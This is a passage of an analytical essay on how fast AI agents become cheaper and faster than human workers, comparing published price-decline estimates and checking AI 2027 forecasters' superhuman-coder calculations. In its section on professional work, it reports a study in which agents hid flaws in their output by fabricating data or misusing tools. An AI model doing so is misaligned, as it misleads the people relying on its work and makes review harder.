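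In 2026 Redwood Research followed this with an analysis of METR's actual runs and found that cost ratios had not risen across successive frontier models. When it capped spending at 1/32 of human cost, time horizons still doubled about every 3 months.

The cap is almost exactly the SC's cost condition, since 1/32 is just below 1/30. The result suggests that the horizon available at an SC's price also grows exponentially. A capped horizon is still shorter than an uncapped one, so the cheap version of a capability arrives later than the expensive one. If the capped horizon were a quarter as long, for instance, the delay would be two doublings, or about six months. Under Ord's view that delay keeps growing, and under Redwood's it stays roughly constant.

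The analysis uses METR's runs, so it also depends on METR's tasks and human baselines. If a maintainer would be 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR timed, a cap of 1/32 of their cost is roughly 1/6 to 1/2 of the maintainer's cost. This error changes the level of the cap but has little effect on the doubling time if it is about the same for short and long tasks. It may be smaller for long tasks if familiarity with the code matters less on them.

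Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to Ord in February. It mostly addresses another of his essays, on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and mentions hourly costs only in passing. Epoch accepts that a model doing something new often needs many more steps, and that the cost can be considerable at first. But it objects that every model in Ord's comparison was state of the art at its release, so his data can't show how cheap the same capability becomes later.

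For example, Epoch AI compared how many tokens two models needed to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost fell by about two-thirds. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold per year, but warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

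Epoch's argument is about how long a high price lasts, so it's compatible with Jurkovic's guess that the first system will be expensive. At Epoch's rates, a system that costs ten times as much as a person would take 12 to 17 months to fall to human cost, and one that costs a hundred times as much would take two to three years.

The measured ratios suggest a cheaper start than Jurkovic's best guess does. The highest in Ord's data is 2.9 for o3, or about 6 if we count two attempts per success. That is still short of the tenfold excess at the low end of Jurkovic's range, and METR's estimated prices may have inflated the o3 figure. The data can't rule out that months-long projects behave differently from tasks of an hour or two. The shape of the curves gives some reason for concern, because the first model to manage a task usually does so near its own limit, where costs are highest. Later models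 do the same task well within their limits and much more cheaply.

### Comparisons on professional work

Studies outside software also find that agents are much faster and cheaper than people, and they show more clearly how much the comparison leaves out. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents finished 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. If "88.3% faster" means 88.3% less time, the agents were about 8.5 times as fast. They were also 10 to 26 times cheaper. Both results are close to what Lifland and Jurkovic read from METR's data.

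But the agents' work was worse, and they often hid its shortcomings by making up data or misusing advanced tools. A cost ratio is a fair comparison only if both sides deliver the same thing. Fabricated data also makes checking more expensive, because a reviewer has to trace the numbers back to their source even when a result looks complete.

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience drew the tasks from their own work, and each task called for a product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A typical task takes an expert 7 hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the models' output with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the output of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

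OpenAI found that the models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than the experts, which would cut a seven-hour task to about four minutes. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) notes that these figures count only the model's running time and the price OpenAI charges developers for access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* adds that in real work people must still review the output, ask for changes and integrate the result. The cost figure also excludes the best model in the test, because Patwardhan and colleagues had no cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok.

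The estimate of human cost is also approximate. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying its estimated completion time by the median wage in the occupation. Experts with 14 years of experience probably earn more than the median, so this method may understate the cost of their work.

To allow for checking, Patwardhan and colleagues also modelled an expert who tries the AI first, reviews the result, tries again if it isn't good enough and eventually does the task personally. They found that AI could still save time and money this way. A simplified version with one attempt shows how much of a hundredfold advantage can survive. Suppose the expert needs an hour to review the output, and 47.6% of outputs are acceptable. The expert then spends

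1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours

on average, plus about four minutes of waiting for the AI. The work goes about 1.5 times faster than without AI, and a model that was a thousand times faster than a person would make almost no difference to that result.

The 47.6% may be too low, because an output that loses to an expert's may still be good enough to use. The graders needed more than an hour per comparison, but they were ranking at least two pieces of work, so checking a single output might take less than the hour assumed here. Better reliability would help far more than lower prices. If 90% of outputs were acceptable, the expert would work about 4 times faster. On a seven-hour task, even perfect output would give only a 7-fold gain if checking it still took an hour. For a 30-fold gain, the AI work and checking together could take no more than 14 minutes.

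GDPval also makes the AI's job easier than an employee's. Each task comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the model answers once. Employees spend time finding out what the task is. The benchmark also excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse with less context.

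Newer models don't seem to get slower as they get more capable, at least in one comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the 2026 model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% in roughly 75 minutes. These times come from simulating how quickly the models would respond. For Astra to be even 5 times faster than a person, the average task would have to take that person more than three hours, so a hundredfold speed advantage may not apply to every kind of work.

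## How quickly do AI systems become cheaper and faster at a given task?

A forecaster who has settled the gap factor and the starting point still needs the rate at which AI gets cheaper and faster. Published estimates of the fall in price range from about 40% a year to 900-fold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers price different things, such as a million tokens, a completed test or a typical model on the market. There is less evidence on speed because price studies usually don't record it.

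### Following the price of a fixed score

Developers seldom change a model's price after its release, so the price history of a single model shows almost no progress. Buyers save money when a new, cheaper model matches an old one. To measure these savings, researchers choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit an exponential curve to those prices. The improvement factor for that score is the factor by which the curve falls in a year.

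METR (2026) uses the term "expenditure at fixed score" for the least an evaluator must spend for a system to reach a target score. This amount is finite only if the system can reach that score. A price trend therefore begins with the first model to reach the score, and that model is often expensive.

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published widely cited estimates in 2025. One of their examples starts from GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

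| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted curve falls 40-fold a year, while using only the first and last prices gives 27-fold a year. Neither rate matches an actual year very well, because the price fell about 115-fold between November 2023 and May 2024, then by less than 10% over the next seven months.

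Cottier and colleagues repeated the calculation for six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. They tracked the price of reaching each score that was a record when a model first achieved it, provided they had at least four prices to fit. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When they excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. The data also includes the 280-fold fall that Lu used, from $20 to $0.07 for a model that matches GPT-3.5 on general knowledge.

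By Epoch AI's listed prices, the 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. It comes from four models released within seven months, during which the price fell about 62-fold. The last and cheapest, Phi 4, scored exactly 53%, and Epoch gives a standard error of around 3 points for such scores. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have replaced it, and the same fit would give about 150-fold a year. The slowest rates, around 9-fold, are for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo. They cover a year and a half or more, so a single result affects them less.

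Cottier and colleagues were themselves unsure whether the fastest falls would last, since they all came from the most recent year.

### Pricing a whole test

Token prices are misleading if models need very different numbers of tokens for the same task. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can have a lower price per token than other models and still cost more per question. Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason. They also checked six of their price trends against the cost of running whole benchmarks. The two measures mostly agreed. In the case with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of a complete run fell 200-fold.

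Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced complete runs from the start, which let them include reasoning models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by its token prices at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover GPQA Diamond, a set of competition mathematics problems called OTIS Mock AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs. In their main analysis they dropped any model if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower price. They then fitted the equation

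ln(price of a run) = a + b × ln(score / (1 − score)) + c × t,

where t is time in years. The middle term accounts for the extra cost of a higher score, so c measures how the price changes at a fixed score. A value of −2.3 would mean a tenfold fall each year, because e^2.3 is about 10.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise their results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to a superhuman coder's work, but its estimate is the least certain. The central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, based on only 13 prices, and the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

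Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's: they measured complete runs, which include the growing number of tokens that newer models use; they left out the unusually fast early years; and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Token use is a plausible explanation, since only Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models. The early years are a less plausible one, because Epoch's median rose when Cottier and colleagues removed them.

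The rate of price decline also depends on how hard the score is to reach. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single equation for all scores averages over this difference. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the price of a newly reached ability falls quickly at first and more slowly once small, cheap models have it too. A forecaster starting from the first human-level system would then use one of the faster rates, though perhaps only for the first year or so.

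Although any given score gets cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the leading models are larger and reason at greater length. For example, if each token becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, a record run costs 10 times as much as before. When the cost of a run was held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The difference was smaller on the other two benchmarks.

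### A price index for AI

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured AI prices the way a statistical office might measure computer prices, and found a much slower fall. Tracking the same models from month to month shows a fall of only 7% a year, because it misses the savings from new models. Zhu therefore combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model and estimated the market price of a given capability in each month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the entire fall came from better models at similar prices.

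An index of this kind includes models that no careful buyer would choose, which explains part of the difference from Epoch AI's estimates. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above two fixed levels of capability, which is close to Epoch's method, and still found modest price declines. For the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 37% a year. For a level that only the top quarter of models had reached by then, it fell 57% a year, or 2.3-fold. The periods and thresholds differ from Epoch's. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slowly for low scores, which suggests that easy abilities may already have been cheap.

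The fall was also uneven. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but seven months are too few to show whether the trend has ended or will resume when another cheap model is released.

Zhu also tested how much the result depends on benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Such leaks would raise newer models' scores and exaggerate the fall in price. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, as would be expected if questions had leaked. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the yearly fall in price from 40% to 29% in the main analysis. In another analysis, which treats each capability estimate as exact, it reduced the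 fall from 59% to 32%. Two benchmark scales can therefore rank models in the same order and still imply quite different price trends, because the trend depends on how much better each model is.

For a company that wants work done, the price per completed task matters more than the price per token. Zhu calculated it by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. A single regression over all the data from April 2025 onward gives a rise of 36% a year. Moving 7-month windows, with results starting in September 2025, give a rise of 120%, while 13-month windows, with results starting in March 2026, give a fall of 38%. Every interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the price per task is rising or falling. Zhu published an earlier per-task result in August 2026 and withdrew it in November.

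The main weakness is that Zhu took the token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied them to all earlier months. The series also includes only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a separate Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, so it can't be used to test their result. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits, and estimated that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI made this the headline figure of a September 2026 article on AI prices.

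In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These rates track the price of each market tier, not the price of a fixed level of performance. If a new economy model costs as much as the old one but does far more, the price for that tier doesn't fall.

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year | Halving time |
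|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 50-fold (range 9 to 900) | 2.1 months (3.8 to 1.2) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a level of performance | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Complete benchmark runs at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
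| Du | Tokens within a market tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 19 to 13 months |

Estimates that track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance are the closest match for the gap between a first human-level system and a much cheaper one, because a company will stop using an expensive model once it has a cheaper one that does the same work. Among these, estimates that include the number of tokens used are safer than those that track token prices alone. They put the fall in cost at about 5-fold to 13-fold a year.

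### Price per token, tokens per task, tokens per second

The cost of a task depends on the number of tokens and the price of each. Its duration, apart from waiting for programs and experiments, depends on the number of tokens and the output speed:

time = tokens used ÷ tokens per second

Using fewer tokens therefore saves both money and time, while a lower token price saves only money and faster output saves only time.

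In Epoch AI's comparison on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 needed 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini but cost only about three times less, so each of its tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. Token prices alone would therefore show an increase, even though the total cost fell. If both models produced tokens at the same rate, GPT-5.2 would have finished about 8.6 times faster, so speed would have improved much more than cost.

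Token use doesn't always go down. It rose sharply when developers introduced reasoning models, and it can fall again when they train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. These savings are also limited, because writing out a program of a given length takes a minimum number of tokens.

Whether a cheaper system is also a faster one depends on what made it cheaper.

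| Change | Cost of a task | Time for a task |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses fewer tokens | Falls | Falls |
| A smaller model does the same work | Falls | Falls |
| Chips read from memory faster, at the same price | Falls | Falls |
| The same chips become cheaper | Falls | No change |
| The provider accepts a lower profit | Falls | No change |
| Each chip serves more copies at once | Falls | Rises |

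### How fast is output speed rising?

A price trend can't substitute for a speed trend. Cottier and colleagues list output speed among the useful features that their benchmarks don't measure. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price any provider offered for each model, and the cheapest provider may well be slow. Part of a measured price fall could therefore come from providers serving more users on each chip, which makes each user wait longer.

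There is little direct evidence on speed. OpenAI's simulated times for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor imply that the newer model finishes computer tasks about 1.9 times faster, but they don't show whether it generates tokens faster or needs fewer of them. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, each copy's output rises from 230 to 430 tokens per second during 2027, also a factor of 1.9, but this assumes a switch to a smaller model.

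Epoch AI built an index that compares chips on arithmetic, memory, and communication between chips. It reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Agent capacity measures how much work all the chips can do together. The chips' owners can use the increase to run more copies, run each copy faster, or both.

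If these figures are roughly right, the speed of an individual copy rises more slowly than the price of a fixed ability falls. If output speed doubled each year and token use stayed the same, a system would take almost five years to become 30 times faster. Using fewer tokens per task would shorten that time, but we don't know how much token use will fall on long projects.

### What extra speed costs

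A company can get faster answers from its existing chips by running fewer copies of a model on them. This reduces total output, which is one reason a provider might charge more for faster service from the same model.

In Dean's example, running each copy 30 times faster made a token cost about 15 times as much. If the cost rose smoothly between the slow and fast settings, each doubling of speed would make a token, and therefore a given task, cost about 1.7 times as much, and the task would take half as long. Renting one copy for an hour would cost about 3.5 times as much, since the copy would also produce twice as many tokens.

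In practice, the cost rises slowly for the first increases in speed and steeply for the last ones. A very crowded chip spends most of its time on arithmetic, so removing some copies makes the others faster with little loss of total output. A nearly empty chip spends most of its time reading the model, so removing another copy wastes capacity and barely speeds up the rest.

Falling prices can make some of this extra speed affordable. If costs fall 10-fold a year and a fast token always costs 15 times as much as a slow one, a fast token costs what a slow one did 14 months earlier. If costs fall 5-fold a year, the delay is 20 months. So a forecaster could, within limits, count a fall in price as a gain in speed, but also counting it as a gain in the number of copies would be double counting. Spending more can't push the chips in Dean's example past 1,350 tokens per second per copy. Only a better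 chip, a smaller model or a better way of generating tokens can raise that limit.

### From test questions to long projects

Most of the benchmarks behind these trends consist of separate questions with short answers. An agent working on a project instead takes many steps, such as opening files, running tests and editing code, and at each step the model's input includes a record of all earlier steps. Providers cache the processed form of this record and charge less for tokens they read from the cache.

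*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down a coding agent's token use and spending at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. With little reasoning, 90% of the tokens were cached input, 7% were new input and 4% were output. Because output tokens are expensive, they made up 54% of the bill, while cached input made up 27%. With the most reasoning, cached input's share of the bill rose to 38%.

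The usual price studies weight the tokens differently. Cottier and colleagues and Zhu both use a blend of three parts input to one part output, and neither prices cached tokens separately. If a provider halved its price for cached tokens, the agent's bill would fall by 13% to 19%, but a blended price wouldn't change. Gundlach and colleagues do include cached tokens for SWE-bench Verified, but they had no historical cache prices and used current ones, so their trend doesn't reflect changes in those prices.

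The price of a project also depends on its length. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and the model rereads the whole record at every step. It rereads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the rereading unless the agent shortens its record along the way. An agent that learns to do the same job in half as many steps rereads about a quarter as many cached tokens. Prices for long projects could therefore fall faster than prices for short questions if agents learn to take fewer steps, and more slowly if they don't.

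Long records also make agents harder to serve. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, explains that a provider must either send each conversation to the machines that hold its record or move the record between machines. Long records fill up the fastest memory, so the provider must move some of them to slower storage and bring them back when the agent continues. Tests that send a chip single requests of fixed length don't measure these effects. A new chip that halves the cost of short answers may cut the cost of running agents by less if they are limited by memory rather than arithmetic.

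Reliability can also change the comparison. On one of the five coding tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent that received only the original bug report solved it 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% with more. Because failed runs also cost money, using less reasoning saves money only if each run costs less than about half as much as a run with more reasoning. With better-organised instructions, the success rate on that task was close to 100%. The cost of a task therefore depends partly on how well someone describes it, which trends in model prices don't show.

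None of this shows that agentic work gets cheaper more slowly. The best evidence that it gets cheaper just as fast is Redwood Research's finding that time horizons grew at about the same rate under a tight spending limit, but those tasks were also well specified and mostly much shorter than a real project.

### Better technology or lower margins?

Competition can lower prices by reducing providers' profits, without any technical progress. If a provider sells tokens at four times their cost, it can cut the price fourfold once, but further cuts require lower costs. Extrapolating a price trend that includes such one-time cuts therefore overestimates future declines. A provider may also sell below cost to win customers, but it will eventually have to raise its price or find savings.

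Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies compete to serve the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips. For these models, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics problems. To remove the effect of better hardware, the researchers assumed that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year and divided both figures by the corresponding factor of 1.43. This left price declines of about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year.

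They attribute this remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better training data and small models that learn from large ones. Their source for hardware is Rahman's "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". Dividing by 1.3, as that title suggests, would instead give about 3.6, a small difference.

The choice of models is a more serious problem. When Gundlach and colleagues used all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone would more than account for that. They consider the narrower group, which excludes the beaten models, more relevant because buyers look for the best deal. That seems right for a company choosing a model, but the estimate of 3 depends heavily on the exclusion.

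To estimate the effect of competition, they compared the fall in price for all models with the fall for open-weight ones. The ratio is 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on the mathematics problems, though the intervals overlap in both cases. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* reports a similar pattern on a test of general knowledge, where the prices of open models fell less and more evenly. The difference could mean that margins on closed models shrank, or that their developers found more efficient methods and didn't publish them.

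Epoch AI's view of why prices fell has shifted somewhat. In their original analysis, Cottier and colleagues thought lower margins might explain some of the price cuts but found no clear evidence that they did. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the cuts to both stronger competition and greater efficiency.

Only some causes of falling prices bring the superhuman coder closer. Lower profit margins don't, because an AI company that runs its own model doesn't pay itself a margin. The milestone's definition limits the agents to a share of the company's compute, so cheaper chips help only if the company buys more of them, and a forecast that already includes a growing stock of chips shouldn't count that gain again. On a fixed set of chips, the remaining gain comes from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 3-fold a year, well below the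 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in the price that customers see.

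## How did the AI 2027 forecasters convert a 30-fold advantage into months?

Lifland and Jurkovic published three estimates of the time between an AI system that works at human cost and speed and one with the full 30-fold advantage. Lifland's median is 6.9 months, Jurkovic's is 6, and FutureSearch's is 13.5. All three date from April 2025, before the studies on the cost of complete benchmark runs.

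The forecasters divided logarithms, as in the formula. They worked through several cases and then chose an 80% interval, rather than simply publishing the result. For Lifland and Jurkovic, the interval also determined the median, which their model sets to the geometric mean of the two endpoints.

### Lifland's 6.9 months

Lifland started from Epoch AI's 2025 price trends, which showed prices falling by a median of 50-fold a year, or 200-fold for trends that began in 2024 or later. He expected the cost of a superhuman coder (SC) to fall faster because Epoch's trends leave out savings from using fewer tokens. The trends also start below human cost, and Lifland thought that prices fall fastest when they are high. No amount of spending on GPT-2 would have bought the performance of a 2025 agent, so the cost of a new ability starts out practically infinite and eventually levels off at some physical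 limit. Gundlach and colleagues later found a similar pattern on science questions, where prices fell fastest for the highest scores.

Lifland's evidence from agents came from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of AI code run faster. He compared two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and read off a chart that costs had fallen about tenfold in a third of a year, which is equivalent to about 1,000-fold a year.

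He then discounted this rate because newer data suggested that the improvement between those two versions was unusually large. He also expected an SC to use its computation more efficiently than the RE-Bench agents did. Those agents got their best results by making many attempts and keeping the best one, which exaggerates how much computation a better model saves. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds on 10% needs about 7. An agent that already wastes few attempts would save less computation by improving its success rate.

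Lifland settled on rates between 10-fold and 10,000-fold a year. He doesn't explain the upper rate, which is ten times the RE-Bench rate he had just discounted. One possible justification is that the savings from cheaper tokens and from using fewer tokens multiply. At 10,000-fold a year, a 30-fold fall takes 0.37 years, which he rounds to 0.35. At 10-fold, it takes 1.5 years.

This covers the 30-fold fall in cost, but the SC must also be 30 times faster. Lifland linked the two through the cost of running an agent for one second. If that cost stays the same, a task can become 30 times cheaper only by taking a thirtieth of the time, so the system meets both conditions together. If it doubles, the task must take a sixtieth of the time to become 30 times cheaper. If it falls, the system can become 30 times cheaper while still being too slow.

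The two sources of data differ on this point. Between GPT-4 and Phi 4, the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell about 300-fold, but output became only 3.5 times faster. Lifland inferred that a 30-fold fall in price comes with roughly a doubling of speed, which is correct if both trends are exponential. He also gives a 150-fold fall in cost per second for this pair, but 300 divided by 3.5 is about 86. The two Claude models had the same token prices and similar speeds, 66 and 58 tokens per second, so nearly all of that saving must have come from using fewer tokens. Lifland expected the SC to follow the Claude pattern, but he raised and widened his range to allow for some fall in cost per second, then widened it again "for good measure".

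| Stage of Lifland's estimate | Range | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold cost fall at 10,000-fold to 10-fold a year | 0.35 to 1.5 years | 8.7 months |
| Allowing for changes in cost per second | 0.2 to 3 years | 9.3 months |
| Widened again | 0.1 to 4 years | 7.6 months |
| As published | 1 to 48 months | 6.9 months |

The last two stages lowered the median by about a quarter, although Lifland says only that they widened the range. He halved the lower end but raised the upper end by only a third. To keep the median at 9.3 months, he would have had to raise the upper end to 6 years. Rounding the lower end from 1.2 months to 1 then lowered the median by most of another month.

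A 30-fold fall in 6.9 months is about 360-fold a year, far above the 5- to 13-fold that later studies found for complete runs. The upper end of four years is 2.3-fold a year. No price trend could produce the lower end of one month, since 30-fold a month compounds to more than 10^17-fold a year. The lower end makes sense only if a new model meets the conditions almost at once.

### Jurkovic's 6 months

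Jurkovic said he basically agreed with Lifland's reasoning and added some price comparisons. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. About a year and a half later, GPT-4o mini performed similarly on benchmarks for $0.15 and $0.60. Jurkovic summarised this as a roughly tenfold fall in price per year, but his figures imply 34-fold a year for input, which became 200 times cheaper overall, and 22-fold for output, which became 100 times cheaper.

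Jurkovic also compared the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, priced at $3 and $15, with DeepSeek R1, which roughly matched it half a year later at $0.50 and $2. The price fell 6- to 7.5-fold. He halved that figure because R1 uses more tokens, and the remaining threefold fall in half a year does come to about tenfold a year.

At a tenfold annual fall, however, closing a 30-fold gap takes 17.7 months, almost three times his median of 6 months. Closing it in 6 months would require a 900-fold annual fall. His interval of 1 to 36 months implies only about a 22% chance that the step takes longer than 17.7 months.

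Jurkovic's estimate doesn't follow from his price comparisons. He noted that OpenAI's o3-mini had matched earlier performance on the ARC-AGI puzzles at about a hundredth of the cost. This might mean that costs had begun to fall faster, though he doubted that the puzzles measure relevant abilities. He also thought that the first SC might be cheap from the start. Both possibilities could justify a low lower end for his range. With the upper end fixed at 36 months, a lower end of 1 month gives a median of 6 months.

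His best guess is that the first capable systems would cost 10 to 100 times too much, but this doesn't lengthen the step. The forecast's earlier milestones already require systems to match human cost, so they include the time needed to bring the cost down.

### FutureSearch's 13.5 months

The FutureSearch figure combines the views of two forecasters, who considered three cases.

| Case | Gap factor | Fall per year | Time as published | Time by the formula |
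|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed improves along with cost | 30 | 50-fold | 10.5 months | 10.4 months |
| The system starts at human cost but five times faster | 180 | 10-fold | 29 months | 27 months |
| The system starts at human cost and speed | 900 | 10-fold | about 3 years | 35 months |

Only the middle case shows a real discrepancy. A time of 29 months would require a gap factor of about 260, and the text doesn't explain the difference.

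The forecasters called the 10.5-month case aggressive and the three-year case too conservative, but their median of 13.5 months is only half the result of the middle case. Schwarz explains that FutureSearch expected token costs to fall about tenfold a year and didn't expect the faster trends to continue. At that rate, closing even a 30-fold gap would take 17.7 months. The forecasters therefore seem to have given considerable weight to costs falling faster than tenfold a year, to speed improving along with cost, or to both.

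Schwarz presents the disagreement as FutureSearch's 13.5 months against 6.5, which is roughly the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians. But FutureSearch's interval, 4.5 to 36 months, has the same upper end as Jurkovic's, so the two differ only in how quickly the step could happen if everything went well. Raising Jurkovic's lower end from 1 month to 4.5 would raise his median from 6 months to 12.7.

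### The December 2025 correction

In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic redid Lifland's calculation using speed and number of copies instead of speed and cost. This gives a gap factor of 27,000 in units of parallel labour.

On the RE-Bench trend, an agent needs ten times fewer tokens for a task after four months. This counts as a 100-fold gain in parallel labour, and three such periods fit into a year:

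t = log(27,000) / log((10²)³) = 4.43 / 6 = 0.74 years.

On Epoch AI's trend, tokens become 30 times cheaper while each copy generates them twice as fast, which counts as a 60-fold gain. The note assumes that this takes nine months:

t = log(27,000) / log(60^(12/9)) = 4.43 / 2.37 = 1.87 years.

Both calculations are correct, but the note doesn't say where the nine months come from. A 30-fold fall in nine months is about 93-fold a year, which is between Epoch's overall median of 50 and its median of 200 for recent trends. At 50-fold a year, the answer would be 2.2 years.

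The correction raises the time needed for a 30-fold improvement from 5.9 months to 8.9 on the full RE-Bench trend, and from 9 months to 22.4 on Epoch's trend. The increase is larger on Epoch's trend because cheaper tokens mostly add copies, which count for less than speed.

The note doesn't give a new overall median. The geometric mean of the two corrected times is 14 months, about double the original 6.9 and close to FutureSearch's 13.5. Lifland expected an SC's progress to resemble the RE-Bench case, which favours the shorter time. But the corrected calculation uses the full 1,000-fold annual fall in tokens per task, which he had previously discounted. With a 100-fold annual fall, the answer would be 13 months.

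The forecasters' later work, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also describes the SC in terms of speed and copies.

### The four-month version

The simpler of the two forecasting methods also uses a reduced version of the 6.9-month estimate. This method extrapolates METR's time horizon until it reaches the length required for an SC, then adds an adjustment for cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic set the adjustment at 4 months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months. They cut the original estimate "by about 50%" to account for AI's starting advantage of 5 to 10 times in cost and about 5 times in speed.

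The formula can be used to check that reduction. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold head start covers ln(5) / ln(30), or 47%, of a 30-fold gap, and a tenfold head start covers 68%. At a constant rate, closing the rest of the gap takes 3.6 months after a fivefold head start and 2.2 months after a tenfold one.

A cut of about half is therefore right for a fivefold head start but too small for a tenfold one. Since the SC must meet both conditions, the time depends on whichever condition is further from being met. A system with a fivefold lead in speed still needs to become 6 times faster, however cheap it already is. This supports the forecasters' choice if speed improves at the assumed rate.

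The 30-fold advantage should shorten the time by a smaller fraction after the December correction, because it covers only about a third of the doublings in the 27,000-fold gap. Reducing the corrected times by a third gives about 6 months on the RE-Bench trend and 15 on Epoch's, compared with 4 in the original method.

Even so, this adjustment is a small part of the total. Lifland's central requirement was a 10-year time horizon on METR's tasks, or 20,000 working hours. Reaching it from the starting point of 15 minutes takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months each. Jurkovic's requirement, a time horizon of about a month and a half, takes 45 months to reach. Both figures assume a constant doubling time and no help from AI. The method then adds the 4 months for this adjustment and subtracts about 1.2 months because companies may have better models internally than the public ones METR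 tested.

### Adding the gaps together

The forecasters' other method uses the full estimate. It starts from an AI system that scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic consider about the level of the best human given eight hours per task. Seven gaps separate that system from an SC. Each milestone adds a harder requirement to the earlier ones, so the system must reach the milestones in order. The table gives each forecaster's median in months, with the 80% interval in brackets.

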